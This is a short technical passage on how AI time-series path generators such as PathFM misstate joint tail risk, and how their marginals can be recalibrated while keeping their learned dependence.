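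Incorrect dependence has a similar effect even when every marginal is perfect. If ten normal series have a correlation of 0.5 and the model generates them with 0.4, every quantile of their total is 8.5% too close to the mean. Chen and Wang (2026), in *From Vector Autoregressions to AI-based Time Series Forecasting*, make the general point that being able to sample joint paths does not make their distribution easier to estimate. A path generator needs joint extremes in its training data, just as a copula does. Training on many datasets supplies more of these extremes, but they may come from series that behave differently from the user's.

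The design of the network also affects the tail. PathFM starts from normal noise. If the network stretches that noise by no more than a fixed factor, the compressed values have tails no heavier than a normal distribution's. Undoing the compression then gives tails like a lognormal's, which are heavy but, far enough out, lighter than any Student t's. In the diffusion-copula study, modelling the marginals separately with Student-t components avoided this kind of limit.

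A forecaster can similarly correct a path generator's marginals without changing its dependence. If past forecasts for every series were 9% too narrow, stretching each series' simulated values by 10% around their median corrects the marginals and widens the total by the same proportion. Another option is to replace PathFM's values with quantiles from TimesFM-3 while keeping the order of PathFM's paths, which would combine the better marginals with the learned dependence. Neither change affects how often several series fall in their tails together, so the forecaster still has to compare that frequency with past data.
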